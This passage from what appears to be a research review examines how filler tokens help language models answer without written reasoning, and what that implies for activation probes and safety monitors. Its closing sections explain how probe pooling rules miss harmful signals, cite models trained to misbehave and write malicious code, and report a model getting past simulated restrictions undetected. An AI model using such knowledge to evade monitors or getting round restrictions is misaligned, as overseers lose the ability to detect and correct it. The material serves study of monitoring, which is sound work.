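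Low correlation alone would not establish an ensemble, because the model also has to combine the estimates. If it does, its answer should follow the average or most common estimate across positions more closely than the estimate at the single best position. A transplant could test whether later positions copy earlier ones. If replacing tungsten's 74 with iron's 26 at one early position made later positions switch to 26 as well, they would be copying the number rather than looking it up again.

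## Masking, patching and probing filler in Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues found that filler can help Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, answer multiplication questions without worked examples even when the filler positions cannot attend to the question. Repeated attempts at the question cannot explain the gain in that case, because the model has no access to the question at those positions. In DeepSeek V3, by contrast, Brauer and colleagues found that the content of the filler positions is specific to the question. Other tests on Qwen3-235B give more support to an ensemble, because they find information spread thinly across all the filler positions, but several other explanations fit these results equally well.

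### Thirteen models on two tasks

Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the same 1,000 problems for each task and told them to answer immediately. Each multiplication problem had two four-digit numbers, and the arithmetic problems followed Greenblatt's format. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100, which takes about 200 tokens. The table shows nine of the models.

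| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler (%) | Multiplication, without → with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
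| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |

Opus 4.5's ten-point gain on multiplication is the largest in that column and far too large to be due to chance. None of the seven open-weight models clearly gained on arithmetic. Low starting scores don't fully explain their lack of clear gains, because DeepSeek V3.2 started above Sonnet 4.5, yet only Sonnet gained. If filler helped only by averaging partly reliable attempts, both should have improved, unless DeepSeek's attempts share nearly all their errors.

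Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic is the least reliable figure. For most models, the researchers began the reply with "Answer:", as Greenblatt had, but the interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not allow this. Opus 4.6 often wrote out its reasoning anyway, and the researchers discarded those replies. Models do this more often on hard problems, so the remaining replies are mostly to easier ones. The reported margins of error imply that only about 80 of the 1,000 replies with filler remained, compared with about 400 without it.

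Opus 4.5 shows how large this selection effect can be. When it wrote its own counting filler on arithmetic problems, it reasoned in 61% of replies, and 67% of the replies without reasoning were correct. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, the reasoning almost disappeared and accuracy was 57% to 58%.

Filler also helped Opus 4.5 only when it came after the question. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the problem added 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On arithmetic, accuracy rose 6.7 points with the filler after the problem and fell 1.6 points with it before. This is evidence against prompt shift in that model, at least in forms that do not depend on the filler's position.

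### Filler types and worked examples

Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 types of filler, including counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states and random tokens. Each type used the same sequence for every problem. With ten worked examples, almost every type helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it. For Qwen3-235B, every type helped with counting the variables in a short piece of code, only some helped with multiplication, and none helped with arithmetic, where the model rarely succeeded anyway.

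Without worked examples, some types of filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication, but random numbers and digits of pi lowered it. With five or ten examples, the ranking of filler types reversed, and the types that had been most harmful gave the best results.

The filler types differ much less with examples than without them. With 100 filler tokens and no examples, the types changed accuracy by 0.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. With ten examples, the average was 0.8 and the standard deviation 1.2. Chance could produce a spread of up to about 1.4 points with 1,000 problems per type, so any single difference with ten examples may be noise. But the reversal is probably real, because it appears with both five and ten examples.

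An ensemble in which only the number of extra positions matters cannot explain these differences, but a more complex one could. Without worked examples, the model might treat random digits after a multiplication problem as part of the problem, which would disrupt every attempt. Worked examples could teach it to ignore those digits. But prompt shift explains the reversal at least as easily, because the same tokens can affect a model differently when it is already in a different state.

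Filler can strongly change a model's general behaviour. With ten examples and no filler, a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems, but it solved none after a list of animals. The animal names made it abandon the short answer format and write at length, even when they made up only a quarter of the filler. On the same problems, filler made of Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the previous two) raised its accuracy by 1.5 points.

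### Exchanging one filler for another

To study how filler helps, Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a variable-counting task with ten worked examples and 100 filler tokens. They compared animal names, which helped a lot on this task, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little.

Order mattered when the two were mixed. Fifty animal tokens followed by 50 Fibonacci tokens kept most of the benefit of a full row of animals, but the opposite order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. If the model pooled equally weighted attempts from every position, both mixtures should have kept about half the benefit. Early filler may matter more because later filler can attend to it.

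The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler and, at one layer, replaced the residual stream at all the filler positions with the values from a run with animal names. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

| Layer patched | Difference recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 |
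| 10 | 93 |
| 20 | 111 |
| 30 | 114 |
| 40 | 79 |
| 50 | 54 |
| 60 | 40 |
| 70 | −13 |
| 80 | −7 |
| 90 | −6 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit emerges in the early layers, but the high values there are almost unavoidable. At layer 0, the residual stream contains little more than the tokens themselves, so replacing it is nearly the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, and every later layer then works from those names. The researchers acknowledge that early activations might steer later computation without containing its results.

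The decline after layer 30 is more informative. A patch at layer 60 changes what other positions can read from the filler in later layers, but not what they have already read. Since recovery falls from 114% at layer 30 to about zero at layer 70, the answer position probably reads most of what it uses from the filler between those two layers. That leaves more than 20 of the model's 94 layers for using the result, so the timing is compatible with an ensemble.

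Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only what differs between two runs. If one prompt mentions the Colosseum and the other the Louvre, patching can locate where a model handles the landmark, but not where it detects that the text is English. In the Qwen3-235B test, the two runs differed in their filler text. If both kinds of filler held attempts at the same count, patching would not reveal anything those attempts had in common. The DeepSeek V3 transplants swapped filler between different questions, so they better test whether filler holds anything about the question.

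### Single positions and the whole span

Patching a single filler position in Qwen3-235B recovered nothing. A large ensemble would produce this result, because if 100 positions contributed equally, each would account for about 1% of the benefit. Even if animal names were 20 points better than Fibonacci numbers, patching one position would recover only 0.2 points, well below the margin of error for 1,000 problems.

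Division of labour among positions can produce the same result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring one component has no effect when the model needs several together, so if the answer requires ten parts from ten positions, patching in one part from the better run may have no effect.

In both cases, testing positions one at a time gives little information about how they work together. Let a and b be signals at two filler positions that do not feed into each other, with normal values a₀ and b₀. If the answer depends on the product (a − a₀)(b − b₀), changing only one signal leaves the product at zero, so the effect appears only when both change.

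*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves that patching one site at a time misses a larger share of a mechanism as the number of sites grows. The proof covers mechanisms that a cubic polynomial can describe, in an idealised network where sites affect each other linearly. One-at-a-time patching cannot detect 30.0% of the polynomial's independent terms with two sites, 71.4% with five and, according to the paper's formula, 99.8% with 100.

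This does not mean that real models contain such hidden interactions. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues found that changing one attention head altered the effect of a later head by only about 2.6% in the typical run. They studied attention outputs rather than filler positions, but their results suggest patching filler positions in groups of, say, 5, 10, 25 and 50. Recovery should rise steadily from the smallest groups if the positions hold interchangeable attempts, but stay low until nearly every position is patched if the model needs all the parts together.

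Baherwani and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the correct count from the activations. Chance accuracy was 20%. A probe on a single position found no meaningful signal, but probes on the average over the whole span did much better:

| Layer | No filler (%) | Fibonacci (%) | Animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
| 30 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 67.3 |
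| 45 | 41.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 |
| 60 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 65.3 |
| 75 | 56.0 | 54.7 | 70.0 |
| 90 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 69.3 |

Every figure is a multiple of 1/150, so the test set probably had 150 problems and each accuracy has a standard error of about four points. This would explain why the figures without filler vary so much from layer to layer. From layer 15 onwards, accuracy averages about 15 points higher with animal names than with no filler, and this gap is probably too consistent to be noise.

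In a population code, averaging across positions typically reveals information that single positions don't. In a simpler case with a yes-or-no answer, the signal at each position might be so weak that a probe gets only 52% right. Averaging 100 positions raises this to 69% if the noise is independent across positions, but only to 56% if the noise has a correlation of 0.12. Measuring how probe accuracy grows with the number of positions averaged would therefore provide evidence about how independent the noise is.

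A strict division of labour would also produce this result, because a count is a sum. Suppose the code assigns values to x, y and z, and the model marks each variable at a different filler position. Three of the 100 positions then hold a 1 and the rest hold a 0. A single mark tells us whether the code uses that variable, but very little about the total. The 100 marks average 3/100, so a probe can read the exact count from the average, even though no position has processed the whole problem or duplicated another's computation.

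General information about the code could also help the probes. Longer pieces of code probably assign more variables, so weak traces of length at many positions would let a probe beat chance. Such general information does spread across tokens. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), simple classifiers could identify a prompt's task from many of its formatting tokens. If animal names made Qwen3-235B represent the code more clearly at every position, the probes would improve even if the filler positions did no counting.

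### Filler cut off from the question

Attention masks, which kept the attempts separate in the networks built to run an ensemble, provide a more direct test because they can prevent the filler from reading the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication with a mask that stopped the filler from reading any earlier text, including the question. The filler tokens could still read each other, and the answer position could read both the filler and the question.

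Since the filler was the same count for every problem, its activations under this mask could not depend on the numbers to be multiplied. The filler positions could not attempt the problem, compute a part of it or read it again. These are the results without worked examples:

| Comparison | No filler (%) | Filler (%) | Filler cut off from earlier text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
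| Additional | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |

In the main comparison, filler raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and the mask reduced that gain by only 0.2 points. In the additional comparison, the gain was slightly larger with the mask than without it. The two scores without filler differ by 15 points in what seems to be the same setting, so some detail of the prompt or software probably changed. But the mask had little effect on the gain in either comparison.

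A 3.6-point gain on 1,000 problems would be weak evidence by itself. The average log-probability of the correct answer is a more sensitive measure, and it rose by 0.63 with ordinary filler and by 0.64 with filler that could not attend to the problem. If these are natural logarithms, both kinds of filler nearly doubled the probability of the correct answer on a typical problem.

Ensemble inference, division of labour and re-reading therefore cannot explain the gain that remains under the mask. The obvious alternative is some form of prompt shift. The answer position might benefit from reading the same fixed vectors each time, from attending less to other text, or from being further from the question. The model may still attempt the problem at the filler when it can and gain from a different mechanism when it cannot, but two mechanisms producing almost exactly the same gain would be a strange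 coincidence.

The lack of worked examples in the main comparison may explain why prompt shift can help here. With ten worked examples and no filler, Qwen3-235B scored 70.3%, so it had about 13 points to gain in the main comparison from whatever the examples provide. Filler may provide a little of the same benefit. Something similar may have happened with Opus 4.5 on sums of two facts, where repeating the question largely made up for the lack of worked examples.

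The masking results with ten examples are harder to interpret because filler had raised accuracy little or not at all, which left little gain for a mask to remove. Counting filler lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 67.9%, and hiding the examples from it made no difference. Random numbers raised accuracy by one to four points. Hiding the question from them changed accuracy from 67.0% to 67.5%, and hiding all earlier text changed it from 66.4% to 68.4%. These results give no evidence that the filler needed access to the question, but repeated runs without a mask differed by almost two points, so the test could have missed small effects.

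Baherwani and colleagues also masked the filler tokens from each other. Without worked examples, this lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%. They take this as a hint that the filler tokens build on each other, but it is weak evidence because accuracy with ordinary filler varied from 47.2% to 50.8% between runs.

The clearest result, from masking, covers one model, one task and one type of filler. The masking tests used only multiplication, so the result can't be extended to variable counting, where patching and probing suggested distributed information. It also fits poorly with the evidence from other models. Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from filler placed before the question, and exchanging filler between questions in DeepSeek V3 made the other question's answer more likely. A useful next test would be to apply the same mask to DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations, where filler helped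 it most. If most of that gain disappeared, the gain would depend on the filler positions attending to the question, and the masking result would look specific to Qwen3-235B's multiplication.

### Activation shifts without extra tokens

Shi and colleagues shifted a model's activations by placing slashes before the question. Such shifts are one way that fixed, meaningless tokens could improve answers. Their Activation Redistribution Module (ARM) gets similar gains without adding any tokens to the prompt, so the model has no extra positions where it could make more attempts.

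On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, slashes raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 44.9%, and ARM raised it to 45.8%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slashes raised accuracy from 72.4% to 75.0% and ARM to 73.4%. These gains may be overestimates, because Shi and colleagues chose ARM's settings separately for each model and benchmark.

Their experiments also had a different set-up. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the slashes helped only when placed between the system prompt and the question. When the slashes came at the end of the input, Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeated them and scored zero. The account is therefore a possible but untested explanation of the masking result.

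The choice of token mattered in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as it did in Qwen3-235B. Slashes raised the model's score from 63.6% to 66.8%, while question marks lowered it to 58.2%. Repeating the word "he" 55 times also improved results, but a random sentence did not. Shi and colleagues argue that a sentence's meaning interferes with the question.

This account does not easily explain why animal names work better than Fibonacci numbers as filler on variable counting. In Qwen3-235B, replacing the filler's activations at layer 10 recovered 93% of the difference between the two fillers, and replacing them at layer 50 still recovered 54%. Both replacements would come too late to matter if a change in the first layer were the whole explanation. The model's answer must therefore depend on what later layers read from the filler, though that may still be the same for every question.

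### Training Qwen3-235B to use filler

Baherwani and colleagues could not train Qwen3-235B to benefit more from filler. They first fine-tuned it on filler that Opus 4.5 had generated. Accuracy rose, but it rose just as much when the model answered without filler.

*The Temporal Residual* (2026) reports a similar failure. A standard transformer, fine-tuned on reasoning text in which filler replaced 25% to 90% of each trace, lost 1.7 points when it had 1,024 filler tokens before the answer. A modified version that carried an internal state forward between positions gained 10.3 points. Carrying a state forward allows more sequential steps than ordinary filler can, so depth seems to have limited that model more than width did. Training on filler evidently did not teach the standard version to pool repeated attempts, though each version was trained only once.

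Baherwani and colleagues then trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own filler before each answer and was rewarded only if the answer was correct. It settled on NATO code words, colours and fruits after about 30 steps on multiplication, but its choice of filler was still changing late in training on arithmetic.

These preferences did not produce a lasting benefit. Over 114 training steps on multiplication, accuracy without examples or filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. On 10,000 problems after training, the model scored 73.2% without filler, 73.6% when the researchers supplied random numbers, and 73.3% when it wrote its own. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

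Only one result, from repeated sampling, resembles evidence for several attempts. Baherwani and colleagues report that training improved pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, but brought little gain in pass@1, the accuracy of a single sampled answer. They presumably mean the gain from filler, since training itself raised ordinary accuracy considerably.

More varied answers can raise pass@8 without changing pass@1. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both measures are 50%. If it instead has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@8 is 99.6%.

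They speculate from this result that filler lets a model explore several candidate answers in one pass, but they have no direct evidence for this. They add that greater variety between separate samples is enough to explain the pattern.

An internal vote would produce nearly the opposite pattern, because voting makes answers more consistent, even when they are wrong. If each attempt at a problem is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, eight separate samples will include the right answer 94% of the time. But if the model voted among many independent attempts before each answer, it would give that wrong answer almost every time. Exploring several candidates would raise pass@8 only if the model kept them separate until the software picked an answer, and then it would not be combining them into a better one.

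The training method may also account for some of the improvement. Baherwani and colleagues used a rule from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises pass@1, while this rule optimises a mixture of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, weighted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, up to roughly the number of answers sampled for each problem. They sampled 32, so the objective included pass@8. With 32 samples, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets about eight times the weight of one that it solves half the time.

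Tajwar and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen models this way on written mathematical reasoning, and pass@k improved over the original models in seven of eight tests. Pass@8 can therefore rise during training without filler. Comparing answers with and without filler isolates its effect better, and on multiplication, self-written filler added only 1.07 points to pass@8.

That small gain could come from differences in the filler text. When the model writes its own filler, each of the eight samples can contain different words, which may lead to different answers. Changes in internal state could have the same effect. Shi and colleagues found that ARM, which adds no positions, increased both pass@3 and the variety of the models' written solutions.

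Baherwani and colleagues propose sampling many answers from the same stored filler activations. If those activations hold several candidate answers, the samples should vary about as much as when the model writes new filler each time. If the variation instead comes from differences in the filler text, most of it should disappear.

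## What redundancy would mean for probes and monitors

When a model gives a one-word answer, an auditor who wants to know how it got there has only activations to read. How to read them depends on whether the extra positions form an ensemble. If many positions compute the same quantity, the auditor should combine them, since the signal at each may be too weak to read alone. If the positions compute different parts of the problem, combining them can blur those parts together, and the auditor has to find where the model keeps each one. Under a pure prompt shift, the filler positions hold nothing specific to the question, and the auditor would learn more from the question tokens and the answer position.

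### What pooling recovers

The usual tool is a probe, which scores each position for some property, such as whether an intermediate result in the hidden computation is above 100. For a yes-or-no property like this one, signal strength is the gap between the average scores when the property is present and when it is absent, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At a strength of 0.3, a probe on a single position is right 56% of the time if both cases are equally common, which is barely better than guessing.

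Averaging n positions leaves the gap unchanged but shrinks the noise. By the formula for the effective number of attempts, the pooled strength is

0.3 · √( n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) )

where ρ is now the correlation between the noise at any two positions. With 100 positions and independent noise, this is 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. With ρ = 0.1, the hundred positions are worth about nine independent ones, and the pooled strength is only about 0.9.

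| Noise correlation (ρ) | Pooled strength | Right when both cases are equally common (%) | Cases caught at 1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 93 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 86 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 68 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 58 | 3 |

The last column matters most for a monitor, which usually looks for rare events and so has to keep false alarms low. At a correlation of 0.1, an otherwise useful monitor misses more than nine cases in ten. Adding positions would barely help, because pooled strength cannot exceed 0.95 at that correlation.

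Errors shared across the model's attempts limit the model but not the auditor. Suppose the model wrongly recalls tungsten's atomic number as 76, and a dozen positions hold 76. The copies help the model little more than a single attempt would. But the auditor wants to know what the model computed, right or wrong, and can read the 76 more clearly from twelve positions than from one. Only noise in the probe's readings limits the auditor, and some of that noise is probably shared too, because a prompt's topic and style can raise or lower the probe's score at every position at once.

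### Rules for combining scores

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sets out the common pooling rules. If s_j is the score at position j, the main ones are:

- last position: s_n
- average: (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n)/n
- maximum: the largest s_j
- learned weighting: w_1·s_1 + w_2·s_2 + … + w_n·s_n, with weights that add up to one

A probe that learns how much weight to give each position is called an attention probe. It scores each position with a trained query vector, and these scores determine the weights (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

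Whether to use an average or a maximum depends on how the signal is spread across positions. The table below shows the share of cases each rule catches at a 1% false alarm rate, with independent noise at 100 positions.

| Signal | Average (%) | Maximum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.3 at every position | 75 | 3 |
| Strength 4 at one position, none elsewhere | 3 | 61 |

An ensemble would look more like the first row and a strict division of labour more like the second, so an auditor who picks the wrong rule could miss nearly everything.

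Google DeepMind ran into this problem with a real monitor, which used probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The training prompts were short, but some test prompts were close to a million tokens long, and the harmful request was only a small part of the text.

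| Pooling rule | Attacks missed in long prompts (%) | False alarms on harmless long prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Learned weighting | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum (summed over several scores per token) | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Learned weighting within short windows, then the maximum | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Averaging the scores diluted the request among many harmless tokens. Taking the maximum detected it, but the largest of a million noisy scores tends to be higher than the largest of a thousand, so a threshold set on short prompts produced more false alarms on long ones. With more scores per token, taking the maximum raised a false alarm on 82% of the harmless long prompts.

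The compromise in the last row averages over windows of ten tokens, which removes some noise, and then takes the highest average. It might also work well for filler tokens if a model keeps a number at several neighbouring positions. Training a learned-weighting probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that learned weighting of positions did worse than a plain average in the settings tested, even after a correction for class imbalance. A probe could in principle match the average by learning equal weights, but it needs enough examples to learn which positions matter. In a pure ensemble of equally good positions, equal weights are already the best choice, so learning the weights could only add error.

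The rule for combining token scores also has to match how the probe was trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then used them to score every token. Taking the maximum score did worse than using the last token alone in all six comparisons. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

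None of these comparisons involved filler. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3-235B, where probes by Baherwani and colleagues failed on single positions but worked on the average over the whole span.

### Two ways to misread a redundant model

Tests on one position at a time, such as the patching of Qwen3-235B, can miss a large ensemble. Suppose a model pools 100 independent signals of strength 0.3, one from each filler position, and gets 93.3% of yes-or-no questions right. Deleting any one position would lower its accuracy only to 93.2%, so an auditor who deleted each in turn could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the filler. Deleting half the positions at once would lower accuracy to about 86%.

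Averaging can also mislead by hiding a minority of positions that hold a different answer. Suppose a model has to add 74 and 6. Seventy positions hold 80, but thirty hold 68, as if the model had subtracted. The average of these numbers is 76.4, which no position holds. If the auditor averages the scores of vocabulary tokens instead, 80 comes first, and the auditor may miss 68 in second place. Brauer and colleagues' decoder also adds up scores over all positions, but its list of 50 tokens leaves room for a second candidate.

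Positions that disagree with the majority matter because the model may not give the answer encoded at most positions. In Datta and colleagues' letter-counting tests, the correct count was usually readable in most layers even when the model gave a default answer. A safety auditor may also care about a plan that the model represented but did not act on, which could be visible at only a few positions.

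The simplest precaution is to look at the scores position by position before averaging them. Another precaution is to use a probe that is sensitive to how features vary together. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes covariance probes, which average the products of pairs of features across positions. If 70 positions hold only the value 80 and 30 hold only the value 68, the product of the two signals is zero at every position. If every position holds a blend of 0.7 and 0.3, the product is 0.21. A plain average is the same in both cases, but a covariance probe can distinguish them.

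### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

If the filler positions make partly independent attempts at an answer, their disagreement could indicate how sure the model is. A split of 55 to 45 among 100 positions would suggest less certainty than agreement at 95 of them. An auditor with limited time could check the least certain answers first. This use of filler positions is untested.

Shared errors would make the model look too certain. When errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance between positions includes only the unshared part, (1−ρ)σ². If 100 estimates are each typically off by 2 and ρ is 0.9, they will scatter around their average by only about 0.6. An auditor who treated them as independent would expect the average to be off by about 0.06, when it is typically off by 1.9.

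Disagreement between positions is also meaningless if they hold different quantities. If one dot holds 74 and another holds 6, the model may be storing two addends. The auditor therefore has to establish that the positions hold estimates of the same quantity before interpreting their differences.

A useful test would record the spread between positions on many questions and check whether a wide spread predicts wrong answers. It should also compare the spread with the probability the model assigns to its answer. That probability is much easier to obtain, so the spread would be worth measuring only if it improved on predictions made from the probability alone.

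### How readable trained latent reasoning is

Some researchers train models to reason in vectors instead of words. Two designs, Coconut and CODI, feed the final-layer vector at one position back in as the next input. These vectors, called latent tokens, give the model extra depth, as written reasoning does.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained both designs on arithmetic word problems, using GPT-2 Small and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each model had six latent tokens. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

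The researchers applied the logit lens to each latent token and kept the ten highest-ranked vocabulary tokens. A search program then worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared earlier. Depending on the model, it found a complete expected solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems. It found random solutions from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the length of the lists alone does not explain the matches.

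Those figures treat numbers in the question as available for any step. If every number has to appear in the latent tokens, the best model's figure falls from 93% to 65%, and the other three fall to between 8% and 17%. The weaker three mostly represent the results of steps without the numbers that went into them. This is less of a problem for an auditor than it sounds, because the auditor can read the question and only the intermediate results are hidden.

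When the models answered incorrectly, the program still found an expected solution 24% to 36% of the time. In those cases, the latent tokens represented an incorrect solution more strongly than the expected one. An auditor who read only the top candidate would therefore see the reasoning the model followed but miss the expected solution further down the list.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a method that does not need the expected solution. It finds a calculation that could have produced each decoded number, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes as that calculation predicts. In the best model, this gave a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. It succeeded much less often on wrong answers, so failure to find a solution may be a sign that the answer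 is wrong.

On two sets of logic puzzles, however, the latent tokens were mostly unnecessary. The models nearly always gave the same answer when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut off their latent reasoning before it began. Earlier work had proposed that models use these tokens to search many paths in parallel, which is related to the hidden ensemble idea. But models given the same training data did about as well when they answered without latent tokens. The models might still search while they process the question, but the extra tokens do not explain their success.

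The arithmetic results may also be unusually favourable. Both designs learn from written solutions, which could lead them to store intermediate results in a form that the logit lens can read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect the lens to work less well on models that learn latent reasoning with less influence from written language.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a tiny three-layer CODI model on a task with a known chain of steps. At each step, the model multiplies the previous result by a new input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16, the answer.

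In this two-step task, the intermediate result was readable at all six latent tokens, which looks like heavy redundancy. Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input and restored the correct activations one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker before the first latent token recovered full accuracy. Restoring them at the first latent token recovered about 80%, and at the second up to about 70%, but restoring them at later tokens recovered nothing.

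The late copies were readable but apparently did not affect the answer, so an auditor who counted readable positions would overestimate how many attempts the model uses. But because Liang and Pan replaced one position at a time, incorrect earlier copies might have outweighed a single correct late one.

With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. Liang and Pan think the model takes advantage of steps that erase earlier information. For instance, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, which makes much of the earlier calculation irrelevant. When they used prime numbers instead of 50, multiplication no longer erased information, accuracy dropped, and the intermediate results stopped being readable. A latent trace may therefore be missing steps because the model took a shortcut, even when the reading method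 works.

### The Jacobian lens

Both of these studies relied on the logit lens, which treats an activation from any layer as if it used the same coordinates as the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes in coordinates between layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Here it links the activation h at layer ℓ and position t to the final-layer activations at position t and all later positions t′:

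J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers many positions in a thousand ordinary prompts. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context and leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then converts the result into vocabulary scores in the usual way:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ))

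W_U is the model's own matrix for scoring the next token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The Jacobian lens makes more layers readable than the logit lens does, although roughly the first third of the network still gives mostly noise. It also accounts for an activation's effects at later positions, which could be especially useful for filler tokens. The logit lens reads an activation as if the model were about to produce the next token, which after one dot is usually another dot, but a number stored at that dot has its effect later, at the answer.

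The lens has also been used as an auditing tool. In alignment evaluations, it picked up words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that did not appear in the model's output. It was also applied to two models that had undergone training designed to make them misbehave. It picked up "reward" and "bias" in one, and "secretly" and "trick" in the other, which tended to write malicious code. In some tests, the lens showed that a model recognised a scenario as fictional, and removing that recognition could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had missed.

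The basic lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single vocabulary token, and its developers think it captures the model's internal workspace only approximately. It also produces a separate list of words for every position and layer, so an auditor checking a hundred dots would still have to choose a pooling rule, with the same risk of missing a faint signal shared across dots or a strong one at a single dot.

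### The case for monitoring written reasoning

Reading activations is much harder than reading text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which reason in human language offer an unusual opportunity, because monitors can check the text for an intention to misbehave. They accept that this method will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside others. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

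More recent tests support the warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

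凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, describes the finding closest to the filler question. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model tested could solve problems that would take the same student about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and do not show how much of the gain comes from extra token positions, but they do show how much reasoning a monitor could miss by reading only the text.

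AISI also tested monitors that see a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the simulated environment with the weakest protections, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off got past the restrictions without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. The 45% excludes the many episodes in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

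The pessimistic reading is that this trend will continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models become more intelligent. Activation methods would then have to replace it, but they have so far succeeded mostly on short problems with intermediate values that are easy to name.

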